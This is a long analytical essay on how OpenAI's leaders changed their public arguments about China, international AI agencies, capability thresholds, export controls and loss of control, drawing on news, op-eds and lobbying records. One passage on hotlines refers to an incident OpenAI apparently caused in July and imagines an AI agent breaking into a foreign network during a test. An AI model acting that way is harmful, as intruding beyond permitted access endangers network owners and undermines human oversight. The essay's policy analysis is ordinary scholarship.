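Altman briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, France convened the meeting, which was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The United States and China both hold permanent seats on the Council, so Altman was addressing the two governments whose agreement he most needed.

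Altman spoke after the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and said he largely agreed with him. The two main dangers, in Altman's view, were that people could lose control of the future to AI and that AI could concentrate power in too few hands. He told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He said companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control.

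Nobody can show that the risk from a powerful new system is zero, so a government that applied "no level" literally would have to forbid the training altogether. The rule about making a strong case is more usable, but someone has to judge the case. Altman called for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight so that countries could compare their evidence and verify compliance. Verification goes beyond what a purely voluntary standard needs, but he did not propose giving an international agency the power to refuse permission.

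He also asked for rapid incident reports and for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. He said no person, company or country should be able to use the best models to impose its worldview on everyone else. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), he added that people had to reject such a concentration of power even when it would benefit OpenAI.

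China's role remained unclear. ABC News reported that Altman wanted governments "accountable to the people that they serve" to shape the most important decisions. By the standards of his 2024 op-ed, the Chinese government is not one of them. He may have meant only that elected governments should control their own companies. But if only democracies can help write the rules, China could join the forum but would have to follow rules it had no part in writing.

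Altman told the Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing frontier AI development. They may still have slowed down, because a company can release a finished model while holding back a more dangerous one. But outsiders usually can't see what a company has held back, which is a good argument for the verification Altman was requesting.

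### The return of a cap

On 30 November Altman and Brockman revived something close to the cap they had proposed with Sutskever in 2023, calling for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities (ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The limits would rise as people became more confident about safety and as human capabilities grew. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

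In 2023 OpenAI had offered no unit for measuring capability. This time it suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of ten means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower is better. OpenAI also decided to publish how its own scores had changed over time.

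Perplexity takes little computing power to calculate and improves fairly smoothly, so it is useful for tracking progress, but it has weaknesses as a basis for a treaty. The score depends on the test text and how the developer has divided it into pieces, so every laboratory would have to run the test in the same way. A model trained on that text will get a misleadingly good score. And a good score at predicting text doesn't show whether the model can break into a power grid, so inspectors would have to rely on the other tests for much of their assessment.

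Thresholds would also affect the competition between the United States and China differently from the growth limit proposed in 2023, which would preserve the leader's advantage. Suppose there were a reliable scale of capability on which the best American system scored 100 and the best Chinese one 80. If both countries improved by a maximum allowed 10% a year, they would be at about 133 and 106 after three years, and the Americans would still be 25% ahead.

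Under a threshold rule, nobody could pass 110 without proving that their safeguards work. The Americans would get there first and have to stop. If the proof took them several years, the Chinese would catch up. If the Americans found it quickly and kept it to themselves, they would move ahead again while the Chinese waited. Beijing would therefore have good reason to prefer thresholds to a growth limit, as long as the two countries shared what they learned about safety. The joint work on alignment that Altman proposed to Chinese researchers in 2023 would matter even more under this plan.

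OpenAI repeated its 2023 argument for common rules, but also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. That is better evidence that the company is serious than another call for standards, though how much OpenAI gave up depends on how long the pause lasted and what its competitors did meanwhile.

### How this differs from the 2023 proposal

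| Question | 2023 proposal | 2026 proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | Unspecified "major governments" | The United States, working through CAISI and allied institutes |
| Who inspects? | The international agency | National institutes in the September plan; both countries or an international body in Altman's one-page deal |
| Is there a cap? | A yearly limit on the growth of capability, as one option | A coordinated slowdown when needed (June); thresholds that developers must pass (November) |
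| What happens to countries outside? | The agency's authority would cover any project above the threshold, with no method for dealing with a refusal | They would lose access to the forum's technology |

The agency proposed in 2023 would have had more authority than the 2026 forum, but Altman, Brockman and Sutskever never explained why a powerful country would submit to it. The forum would have a clearer way of attracting members, which is an improvement for most of the world. But it would offer the least to China, whose participation matters most after that of the United States.

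The bilateral deal with Xi that Altman proposed could fill that gap because each side would accept limits in return for the other doing the same. China would not need to want anything that OpenAI sells, whereas the forum relies on countries following its rules to get American technology. The two could exist together, with the American and Chinese governments agreeing on limits between themselves and the forum spreading standards to everyone else. OpenAI's leaders did not describe the plan this way, but it is probably the most workable version of what they asked for.

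Inspection would be harder than in 2023, though. Inspectors can still detect a huge training run by tracking chips and electricity. That method is much less useful for determining whether AI systems are designing the experiments, since an automated laboratory and an ordinary one can use the same chips and as much power. To measure recursive self-improvement, inspectors would need records from inside the company. American and Chinese companies would both be reluctant to give those to a body that includes the other country.

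### What the two governments did

Washington and Beijing had tried official talks on AI two years earlier. In November 2023, President Joe Biden and Xi agreed to hold them, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the two sides announced no agreement. That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise is hard to verify, and neither side had to give up anything it was known to want, but it is a limit on AI that both leaders accepted in public. The two governments did not hold a second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office.

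The subject came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Before the delegation left, American officials said they would explore a new channel for regular discussions of AI, and at the summit the two governments agreed to resume talks. Bloomberg Government reported that the summit might also cover complaints, from OpenAI among others, that Chinese developers were distilling American models. The meeting was therefore relevant both to OpenAI's complaint about Chinese companies and to its offer to their government.

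By September the most concrete idea was a hotline. Ruberry described it as a possible "deconfliction" line, which officials would use to stop an incident from turning into a conflict. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track misalignment risks* that OpenAI released its standards plan just after a round of US-China talks. Xi was due at the White House on 24 September, the day after Altman spoke at the UN. At the start of that week, Trump had not yet decided whether to approve the hotline.

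A hotline would do far less than OpenAI's forum, because it would set no standards and slow nobody down. But it needs no inspectors and no agreement on who is in charge, and Trump could approve one while rejecting global regulation, as he did at the UN that week. It would also help with accidents like the one OpenAI caused in July. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network during a test, US officials could call and explain before China treated it as an attack.

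Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, called communication between the US and China a "starting place" and said she was cautiously optimistic (Capelouto, 2026, *OpenAI exec is ‘cautiously optimistic’ about the US working with China*). The two countries' experience with military hotlines suggests that her caution is as important as her optimism. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but Beijing declined.

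## Whether the leaders' views changed

Within three years, OpenAI's leaders described China as a partner in safety research, an authoritarian rival and a possible member of a US-led body. They may have changed their minds as AI improved and Chinese companies caught up, or they may have held one view throughout and told each audience the part that suited it.

OpenAI's leaders left a lot out of their statements and contradicted themselves a few times. The omissions are compatible with a single view, since an op-ed can't cover everything. The contradictions are harder to reconcile with one, because a speaker who makes two conflicting statements either changed his mind in between or didn't fully believe one of them.

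### The case for continuity

Altman was worried that people would lose control of AI before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival, as Huxiu notes. Three months later he emailed Elon Musk to suggest a Manhattan Project for AI. In the email, which became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he reasoned that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI's development, so it would be good if someone other than Google built it first.

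The 2024 op-ed follows much the same logic, with China in Google's place. Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker with Ronan Farrow, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the opponent in Altman's Manhattan Project comparisons was China when the subject was national security and Google when it was business.

Altman raised the idea of a cap on growth three months before the joint 2023 proposal included it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used in training. He has also been fairly consistent about which systems need rules. The 2023 proposal exempted weaker models, and in an October 2026 interview with Politico he opposed licences for models a generation or two behind the best, even if some harm resulted.

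In the same interview, Altman said the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, but not a serious loss of control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*). This is close to the distinction he drew in 2023 between existing products and superintelligence.

Altman warned Politico about both loss of control and concentrated power. He thought it would be even worse for one country to have too much power than for a few companies or people. The passage appears in Russian translation in ИноСМИ's *"Потеря контроля". Глава OpenAI признал* (2026). Fear of both dangers could explain nearly everything he has said since 2023, including the 2023 proposal about loss of control and the 2024 op-ed about power. When the interviewer called OpenAI's support for stricter safety rules something of a reversal, Altman replied that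 he still thought society had to prepare for more powerful AI.

But he offered this formula after the fact, and it doesn't fully fit the op-ed, because "one country" could be the United States, but in 2024 he had treated an American lead as the solution.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, is the main evidence of what its leaders promised before they had a commercial product. They promised to cooperate with other research and policy institutions and said they wanted a global community to work on the problems of artificial general intelligence (AGI). They also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI before OpenAI did, the company would stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

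OpenAI didn't restrict the promise to American projects. Read literally, the promise would have required OpenAI to help a Chinese laboratory that met the conditions, whereas in the 2024 op-ed Altman wanted to make sure no Chinese laboratory got ahead. The two positions are still compatible, because OpenAI would have judged for itself whether a project was value-aligned and could have ruled out any laboratory that answered to the Communist Party.

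In early 2023 OpenAI still cited this clause as evidence that its structure gave it good incentives. Euronews (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company issued new principles without the clause. That month Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

The timing looks bad because OpenAI dropped the promise around the time when, by Altman's own estimate, it might have had to keep it. Two months earlier, in New Delhi, he had said that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. One defence is that the promise assumed a single project would be in the lead. With several companies close together, it would be unclear which one OpenAI should help, and stopping might just leave the race to the others.

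In June Altman and Pachocki asked for an international organisation that could slow everyone down. OpenAI had earlier promised to stop alone under certain conditions, and it now supported restraint that also applied to its competitors. The company's position changed, even if its leaders' view of the danger stayed the same.

### The New Yorker's account of the early years

In an April 2026 investigation, Farrow and Marantz reported that Altman made his 2017 claim to US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while seeking billions of dollars in government funding for OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). Officials found no evidence of the project.

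If this is accurate, Altman was using competition with China to ask Washington for help in 2017, seven years before the op-ed, so China's actions in 2024 didn't first lead him to the argument. This doesn't prove that he was lying, since China announced its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017 and he may have heard rumours and believed them. But The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) still described Chinese strategy as aimed at long-term development.

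The New Yorker also described a "countries plan" from OpenAI's early years. After Page Hedley, a policy adviser, presented ways to avoid an arms race, Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against each other, possibly through a bidding war. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who called it "a prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". Each country would have to pay because it would be dangerous to let only the others pay.

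OpenAI called this description "ridiculous" and said people had at most discussed, at a high level, frameworks "to encourage cooperation between nations". Farrow and Marantz, who reviewed documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked about quitting.

Clark now works for Anthropic, so he has a reason to make OpenAI look bad, but the documents make his story hard to dismiss. OpenAI also concedes in its denial that a discussion took place, and disputes what it was about. In the New Yorker's version, executives considered taking money from the governments that Altman later warned against, while in OpenAI's they were looking for ways to get rival governments to cooperate. Neither version fits the later argument about democracy, and both suggest that keeping autocracies out was not a fixed principle.

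The plan is weaker evidence about Altman personally, because Brockman reportedly proposed it, OpenAI abandoned it, and people can change their minds about China over several years.

### Four texts compared

| Feature | 2023 proposal | 2024 op-ed | March 2025 filing | July 2026 op-ed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's role | Unnamed, but under the agency like everyone else | Authoritarian rival, with which the US should keep talking | Rival in the bottom export tier | Could take part if it followed the rules |
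| International agency | IAEA-style, with inspections and power to restrict systems | The IAEA is "just one potential model" | None | A forum for standards and expert analysis |
| Limits on growth | A yearly cap, as one option | None | None | A forum to protect laboratories from commercial pressure to race |
| Loss of control over AI | A central reason for the agency | Absent | Absent | Within the forum's job of analysing risks |
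| Who leads | "Major governments" | The United States and a coalition of democracies | The United States, with other countries building on its technology | The United States, through the forum |

Altman gave lower priority to the international agency in his 2024 op-ed, and Lehane left it out of the 2025 filing. The idea returned in 2026 as a forum with less authority over developers. Altman still included dialogue with China in the op-ed. Lehane omitted it from the filing but returned to it in May 2026, when he said that China could join a global body.

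OpenAI's leaders stopped discussing loss of control and limits on growth in 2024. They raised them again in 2026, mostly outside the July op-ed, in the June call for a coordinated slowdown, Altman's UN speech in September and the thresholds he and Brockman proposed in November. American leadership, by contrast, grew from a remark to senators in 2023 into Altman's main demand in 2024, and he has kept it since.

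The format partly explains these omissions. Lehane was answering a government request about American dominance, and op-eds are short. But Altman included the history of coaxial cable in his 2024 op-ed, so he could also have included a sentence on the possibility that AI escapes human control.

Two changes were more than shifts in emphasis, and both were Altman's. In 2023 he recommended licences, but in 2025 he called heavy-handed prior approval "disastrous". By November 2026 he wanted developers to prove that their safeguards worked before passing a threshold, which is again a kind of prior approval. In 2024 he also saw "no third option" besides democratic or authoritarian control. The deal between Trump and Xi that he suggested in September 2026 would be a third option, because it would stop either country from getting far ahead in the technology.

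### Altman on chips and American leadership

The democracy argument should be firmest on export controls, because if an authoritarian lead is the main danger, the United States should keep its best chips away from authoritarian governments. *OpenAI goes quiet on China chip controls, in a win for Nvidia* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the administration in March 2025 that it supported keeping China under "strict export controls". Altman was sceptical of such controls that August, saying in The Standard's *Altman warns US may be underestimating Chinas AI surge*, "You can export-control one thing, but maybe not the right thing." He thought China might build its own factories or find workarounds.

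He was doubting that the controls worked, which he could do while still wanting China to stay behind. In the October 2026 Politico interview, he also objected to their aim. According to Huxiu's condensed Chinese version, he rejected the zero-sum idea that only Americans should benefit from AI. He thought much of the policy belonged to the Cold War and treated chips like the centrifuges that enrich uranium. A developer can train a model in one country and send the weights to another over a cable, so he didn't think blocking hardware could solve the long-term problem.

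This is an odd point from someone who has spent three years recommending a nuclear agency as a template for governing AI, but it counts more against national export tiers than against an international agency. Rules based on where the chips are leave a gap if the model can be moved. An agency that tracked large training runs in every country would leave a smaller gap, though it would still struggle to control copies of a model after training.

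Altman told Politico that he still wanted the United States to lead, with the strongest models, the most computing power and the soundest rules. A country can want to lead and still share the benefits. But he no longer seemed to accept Lehane's 2025 conclusion that China should have no access to "democratic AI systems" and should perhaps face tighter chip controls.

OpenAI's lobbying is harder to follow. A federal framework it proposed in June 2026 had a single line on strengthening export controls and didn't name China, Stan reports. On 20 October Politico reported the company had stopped pushing for strict limits. A congressional aide said OpenAI had sided with supporters of the limits but that its position was now "a bit more fuzzy". By mid-November OpenAI was supporting an effort in Congress to restrict China's access to AI chips, according to Seyfferth (2026), in *OpenAI unterstützt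 Kongress-Initiative gegen Chip-Exporte nach China*, citing Bloomberg.

The company's leaders were probably making tactical choices about when to speak about chip controls, or Altman and the policy staff disagreed. The leaders are unlikely to have stopped believing in the controls in October and started again in November.

Altman's praise for Chinese companies is weaker evidence of his views, because it is consistent with wanting either to beat China or to negotiate with it. In February 2026 he called their progress "remarkable" and said that some were near the frontier, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

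### How much the author matters

Altman signed three of the four texts in the table, and Lehane signed the March 2025 filing. One could therefore attribute the hard line to Lehane, a political strategist addressing a Republican White House, and take the cooperative statements as Altman's real views.

Altman's own statements suggest that he himself supported the case for democratic AI against autocracy. The 2024 op-ed was his, and he promoted it himself, telling Axios that he didn't see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington. After Trump's election that November, he posted that it was "critically important" for the United States to keep its lead in "developing AI with democratic values", Fortune (2024) reported. In May 2025 he told the Senate that he wanted the whole world to use American technology. A senior executive would also be very unlikely to send the White House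 a national AI strategy that his chief executive opposed.

Lehane sometimes took a less hawkish line. In May 2026 he said that China could join a global body. In July he was still writing about a "democratic vision for AI", but in the same article he presented US safety laws as groundwork for a global framework.

The tone and some details depended more on the author than the overall position did. Lehane called AI a zero-sum race in January 2025, but Altman later rejected zero-sum thinking about chips. Altman was also calmer than Lehane about DeepSeek.

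Altman wrote about the danger of losing control of AI nine years before the op-ed and returned to it in 2026, after Sutskever had left OpenAI. Sutskever wasn't the reason Altman knew about the danger, but he may have kept it on the company's agenda. His departure two months before the op-ed may therefore only partly explain why the subject disappeared.

### What Altman told different people

Altman made different appeals to senators, the public and Chinese researchers within four weeks in 2023. He can't have changed his mind that often, so he was choosing what to tell each audience. His statements were at least compatible with each other.

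Farrow told WNYC Studios that Altman has a habit of working out what the person he's talking to wants and saying that he wants it too. Farrow also reported Altman's explanation, that people evolve and that he had to adapt to changing circumstances. According to Marantz, Biden administration officials said that Altman used to visit the White House and urge them to regulate more heavily, and complained that the president's executive order on AI didn't go far enough. Farrow said that Altman in effect became an opponent of regulation after Trump took office, though he thought Altman would dispute that description.

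That April 2026 description was out of date by September, when OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules. Farrow and Marantz also relied partly on Altman's former colleagues and rivals, some of whom have reasons to dislike him. But the public statements alone support a milder version of their point.

Altman's beliefs about AI seem steadier than his beliefs about China. He described loss of control as a grave danger in 2015, 2023 and 2026, so he probably still thought so in 2024 and 2025, when he rarely mentioned it in his political arguments. He does seem to have changed his position on prior approval, and then partly changed back. He has portrayed China at different times as the owner of a secret AGI programme, a source of safety researchers, an autocratic threat and a partner in a peace deal. Some of that variation may be honest rethinking. He may also never have had a firm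 view of China and used whichever one suited his argument.

### The evidence that would settle it

Drafts of the 2024 op-ed would be a good place to start looking for evidence of whether Altman's views changed. If he wrote a passage about losing control of AI and an adviser cut it, he still believed in the danger and only his public argument had changed. If he never wrote one and told colleagues that the danger had receded, he had changed his mind. Drafts of the March 2025 filing could show whether anyone proposed talks with China, and who removed the proposal.

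Records of private meetings would help even more, because Altman had less need to please the public there. The dates of his conversations with Biden's officials matter because, if he was still asking them for stricter rules in the summer of 2024, his op-ed left out something he wanted the government to do. Notes from the Geneva meetings with Chinese experts would show whether OpenAI's representatives took the same position in private as Altman did in Beijing. The New Yorker's documents on the countries plan, if published in full, could settle whether executives were discussing a bidding war or a framework for cooperation.

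Musk's lawsuit has already made some of these records public, though the best-known emails from it concern the company's founding. More recent records include a Slack exchange that followed a news story about OpenAI's changing position on chip sales to China. Noam Brown, a senior research scientist at OpenAI, posted a link to the story in a company channel and asked, "What is our policy on chip exports?" OpenAI's policy leaders answered him there, according to The Information's *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*.

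## Why the public argument changed

Most of OpenAI's internal records are private, so dates are the best available evidence for why its leaders changed their argument. On 13 February 2024, Altman was still telling a summit in Dubai that the world would need a unified policy to rein in future advances in AI, according to Fortune (2024). On 25 July, he published the op-ed calling for a coalition of democracies. Whatever changed his argument probably happened between those dates or shortly before them.

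| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Altman seeks US approval for a venture to make AI chips |
| April 2024 | Lehane joins OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Sutskever leaves |
| **25 July 2024** | **Altman publishes the op-ed** |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, a senior policy adviser, leaves |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election |
| 13 January 2025 | OpenAI publishes its Economic Blueprint |
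| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office, and DeepSeek releases R1 |
| 13 March 2025 | Lehane sends OpenAI's filing to the White House |

Trump returned to office and DeepSeek released R1 six months after the op-ed, so neither event can explain it. But both could explain why OpenAI's language became harsher in 2025.

### What OpenAI needed from Washington

In early 2024 Altman was trying to raise billions of dollars for a venture to expand global production of advanced chips. He told some potential partners that he couldn't go ahead without the US government's approval, according to a Bloomberg article republished by TechCentral, and he met the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

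Altman was talking to state investment funds in the Middle East, and a committee led by the US Treasury could review their investments on national security grounds. The Commerce Department had extended its chip export controls to much of the region the previous October. Lawmakers also worried about the Chinese ties of one possible investor, the Emirati company G42, which said that February that it was reducing its presence in China. Five months later, he used the op-ed to ask for clearer rules on foreign investment and export controls, both of which affected his venture.

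This overlap is the best evidence that OpenAI's business shaped the op-ed. It doesn't show that Altman was insincere, because someone who honestly wanted democracies to have more chips would have met the same obstacles. Needing Washington's help also didn't immediately stop him from proposing global rules, since he called for a unified world policy in the same month that he was seeking American approval.

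OpenAI's needs had grown by March 2025, when it asked the government for help with electricity, permits, copyright and state laws. Wright (2025), in *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, gave a cynical explanation for why the company kept mentioning China. In Wright's account, describing China as a grave threat is good lobbying, because Washington will subsidize AI companies and spare them regulation if it believes that beating China is a matter of survival.

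Wright, a journalist, called this a hypothesis and tried a rough test. If it was right, he reasoned, the companies that talked most about the Chinese threat should also ask for the most help. His team gave ChatGPT the filings that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had sent to the White House and asked it to rank the companies on both measures, and it ranked OpenAI first on each.

The test is weak. With only three companies, the same one would top two unrelated rankings a third of the time. Wright acknowledged that the second places seemed to count against his hypothesis, but he thought they fitted it because he considers Anthropic's Dario Amodei more sincere about China than Altman. He held that view before the test, but a hypothesis with an exception for sincere executives is hard to disprove.

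Wright's hypothesis explains why OpenAI cited China in requests that had little to do with it, such as faster approval of government software. It explains changes over time less well, because OpenAI still needed chips and power in 2026, when its leaders began asking for international limits again.

### Lobbying and policy staff

When Altman testified to the Senate in May 2023, OpenAI had not reported any lobbying of Congress. It began lobbying that October with an outside firm and one in-house lobbyist hired from Microsoft, and added a second firm by the end of the year, Bloomberg Law reported.

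Federal law requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending each quarter. Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025) reported that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported $1.75 million for 2024, a nearly sevenfold increase. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026) put the 2025 total at almost $3 million.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
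|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $210,000 |
| 2024 | $1.75 million | About $700,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | $3.1 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.2 million | $3.5 million |

The sevenfold increase is misleading, because OpenAI's 2023 figure covers only one quarter. At that rate it would have spent about $1 million in a full year, so the real growth was around 70% in 2024 and nearly 70% again in 2025. Spending therefore rose at a fairly steady rate before and after both the op-ed and Trump's inauguration. It kept rising in 2026 while the company's leaders were moving back towards international cooperation, so the amount OpenAI spent on lobbying is a poor guide to what it was arguing.

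The disclosure forms also contain little about the content of the lobbying. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 in spending and four lobbyists for the last quarter of 2025. They contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the departments of Commerce and Labor about artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright and privacy. The report does not list China or export controls, though a lobbyist could easily discuss either under "artificial intelligence". *AI Lobby Expands*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that these forms show that a company tried to influence AI policy but not in which direction.

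OpenAI also still spent little on lobbying compared with large technology companies. Meta spent $24.2 million in 2024, about 14 times as much. But the lobbying totals leave out election spending, where OpenAI's executives were more prominent. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Brockman was the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that promotes policies friendly to the AI industry, and described Lehane as a force behind it.

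The policy staff grew faster than the budget. OpenAI told the Financial Times in June 2024 that its global affairs team had grown from three people at the start of 2023 to 35, and that it planned to have 50 by the end of the year, according to Computing's *OpenAI expands lobbying team to shape AI regulation*. The company denied that it aimed to quash regulation. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI hired lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google in April 2026.

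Most of the policy team's early expansion came before the op-ed. In 2023 Altman was largely explaining AI to politicians himself. A year later, dozens of colleagues had the job of understanding what governments wanted to hear, and they would quickly have learned that American politicians cared more about China than about superintelligence. That probably contributed to the change, though hiring a policy team doesn't commit a company to any particular policy.

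### Lehane and the change of administration

Lehane joined OpenAI in the last full week of April 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024). Of the political explanations for the change, his arrival fits the dates best, since it came three months before the op-ed. He had spent years turning companies' interests into political causes, and the op-ed linked OpenAI's need for data centres to the defence of democracy. But no public document shows that he drafted it. Altman also did not need Lehane to tell him that China was a useful argument in Washington, since he had reportedly used it there in 2017.

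Trump could have influenced the op-ed before he won the election. On 17 July 2024, eight days before the op-ed appeared, The Washington Post reported in *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* that his allies were planning military AI projects and a review of "burdensome regulations". Anyone at OpenAI who read the article would have known what a second Trump administration might want.

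The op-ed fits the Biden administration's policies better, though. Biden's officials had restricted chip sales to China, created an AI safety institute, begun linking it with institutes abroad and met Chinese officials in Geneva to discuss AI. Altman supported all of these steps in the op-ed. If he had been writing mainly for Trump's advisers, he would probably have left out the safety institutes and the dialogue with China, as Lehane did the following March.

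Altman also couldn't know who would win the election. Biden had withdrawn four days before the op-ed appeared, and Kamala Harris was not yet the nominee. Competition with China was one of the few subjects both parties might agree with him on. A politically cautious company had a reason to emphasise it whoever won, so the political explanation doesn't depend on Altman expecting a Trump victory.

Trump's victory explains the differences between the op-ed and OpenAI's 2025 statements much better. After the election, the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* reported that the company had tripled its Washington policy team to 12 and expected a friendlier administration. One of OpenAI's main pitches combined cheaper energy for data centres with economic and security competition with China. Lehane made the same case in his March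 filing.

Altman kept some distance from both parties. He announced Stargate beside Trump in January 2025. According to The Information, he was soon planning a fundraiser for Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, his first for a Democrat since 2022.

Politics is a much worse explanation for what Altman did in September 2026. He asked the UN Security Council for international standards in the same week that Trump told the General Assembly he rejected global regulation. A company trying only to please the White House would have waited.

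### The people who left in 2024

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together ran the team working on control of superintelligence, left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Their job was to raise the risk of losing control, and nobody of similar rank was left to ask Altman why he hadn't mentioned that risk in the op-ed.

Miles Brundage is a more useful source on rivalry between countries. He had worked at OpenAI for over six years, led its policy research and then advised its executives and board on readiness for artificial general intelligence. His October 2024 essay, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, warned against the idea that democracies should race against autocracies. He thought encouraging this "zero-sum mentality" made companies more likely to cut corners on safety. He also thought it made an attack on Taiwan more likely, because the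 island is central to the supply of AI chips.

Brundage disagreed with the op-ed even though he expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China. He thought autocratic countries still had enough computing power and technical progress to build very sophisticated systems. A Western lead would therefore not remove the danger, and cooperation would be essential. He wanted governments, companies and researchers to find a way to keep other countries from seeing Western AI as a threat to their safety or their governments' survival.

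The post didn't mention Altman's op-ed, and Brundage didn't give OpenAI's position on China as a reason for leaving. He wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and he felt he had done much of what he set out to do there. He left after the op-ed, so his departure can't have caused it. But it may have made it easier for Lehane to call AI a zero-sum race in January 2025, because Brundage, who had objected to that way of thinking, was no longer there to argue with him.

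Steven Adler, another safety researcher, announced his exit later that month and called the race to artificial general intelligence a very risky gamble. Several experienced people had left by the time Lehane wrote the March filing. But Sutskever, Leike, Brundage and Adler had not come back when OpenAI's leaders returned to international proposals in 2026. Staff changes can explain who stopped making the argument in 2024, but not why others started making it again.

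### DeepSeek, hackers and influence campaigns

Chinese companies were catching up, which could reasonably have made OpenAI's leaders more worried about China. DeepSeek's R1 is the obvious example. It worried American investors when they noticed it a week after its release, but Altman's first response was milder. He called the competition "invigorating", Fortune (2025) reported.

DeepSeek released R1 a week after OpenAI published the Economic Blueprint, so the release can't explain the race language in the Blueprint or the earlier op-ed. It does explain some of what Lehane added in March, including the warning that the American lead was narrowing and the suggested restrictions on Chinese models.

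Altman's op-ed did not mention two earlier examples of Chinese progress in AI. In May 2024 DeepSeek released a cheap model that started a price war among Chinese AI companies, and the following month Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, launched a video generator to compete with OpenAI's Sora. Altman instead cited China's 2030 target and Putin's remark. Both dated from 2017, so they were already available in 2023, when he was inviting Chinese researchers to work on safety.

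Security makes a better explanation because several incidents came at the right time:

- In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had been using OpenAI's models.
- In March American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI secrets while working with Chinese companies.
- In May OpenAI reported that it had stopped covert influence campaigns from several countries, including China and Russia.
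- In early July The New York Times revealed that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023.

OpenAI's executives believed that the hacker in the messaging case was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, but employees feared that China could break in too. These events are a good enough reason for Altman's first demand in the op-ed, which was for better protection of data centres and model weights.

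The threat of theft is a poor reason for the rest of the argument. Hackers can steal from a company whether or not its country has signed a treaty, and the agency that OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have set security standards for every advanced project. Someone who took the threat seriously could have kept that proposal and added stronger protection for American laboratories. More evidence came in June 2025, when Goldman (2025) reported that OpenAI had disrupted users in China who tried to use its models for cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. By then OpenAI's leaders had been making the argument for almost a year.

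Chinese progress is also a reason to negotiate, so it doesn't by itself determine whether someone favors competition or cooperation. If the United States is far ahead, it might hope to control the technology alone, but if Chinese companies are close behind, an American slowdown does little unless China slows too. OpenAI's leaders used Chinese progress mainly as a reason to compete in 2025, then gave more weight to cooperation in 2026 without suggesting that China had become weaker.

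### The return to international proposals in 2026

Altman again raised the idea of an IAEA-like body in February 2026. OpenAI still depended on Washington for chips and power, Lehane still ran its policy team, and Trump was still president, so some other change must explain why Altman returned to the idea.

OpenAI's own explanation is that AI became more dangerous. In September Lehane supported four California bills and admitted OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them. Lehane wrote that the company had reconsidered because of "the recent jump in capabilities we have seen", and that its AI agents could now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Pachocki wrote that month that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

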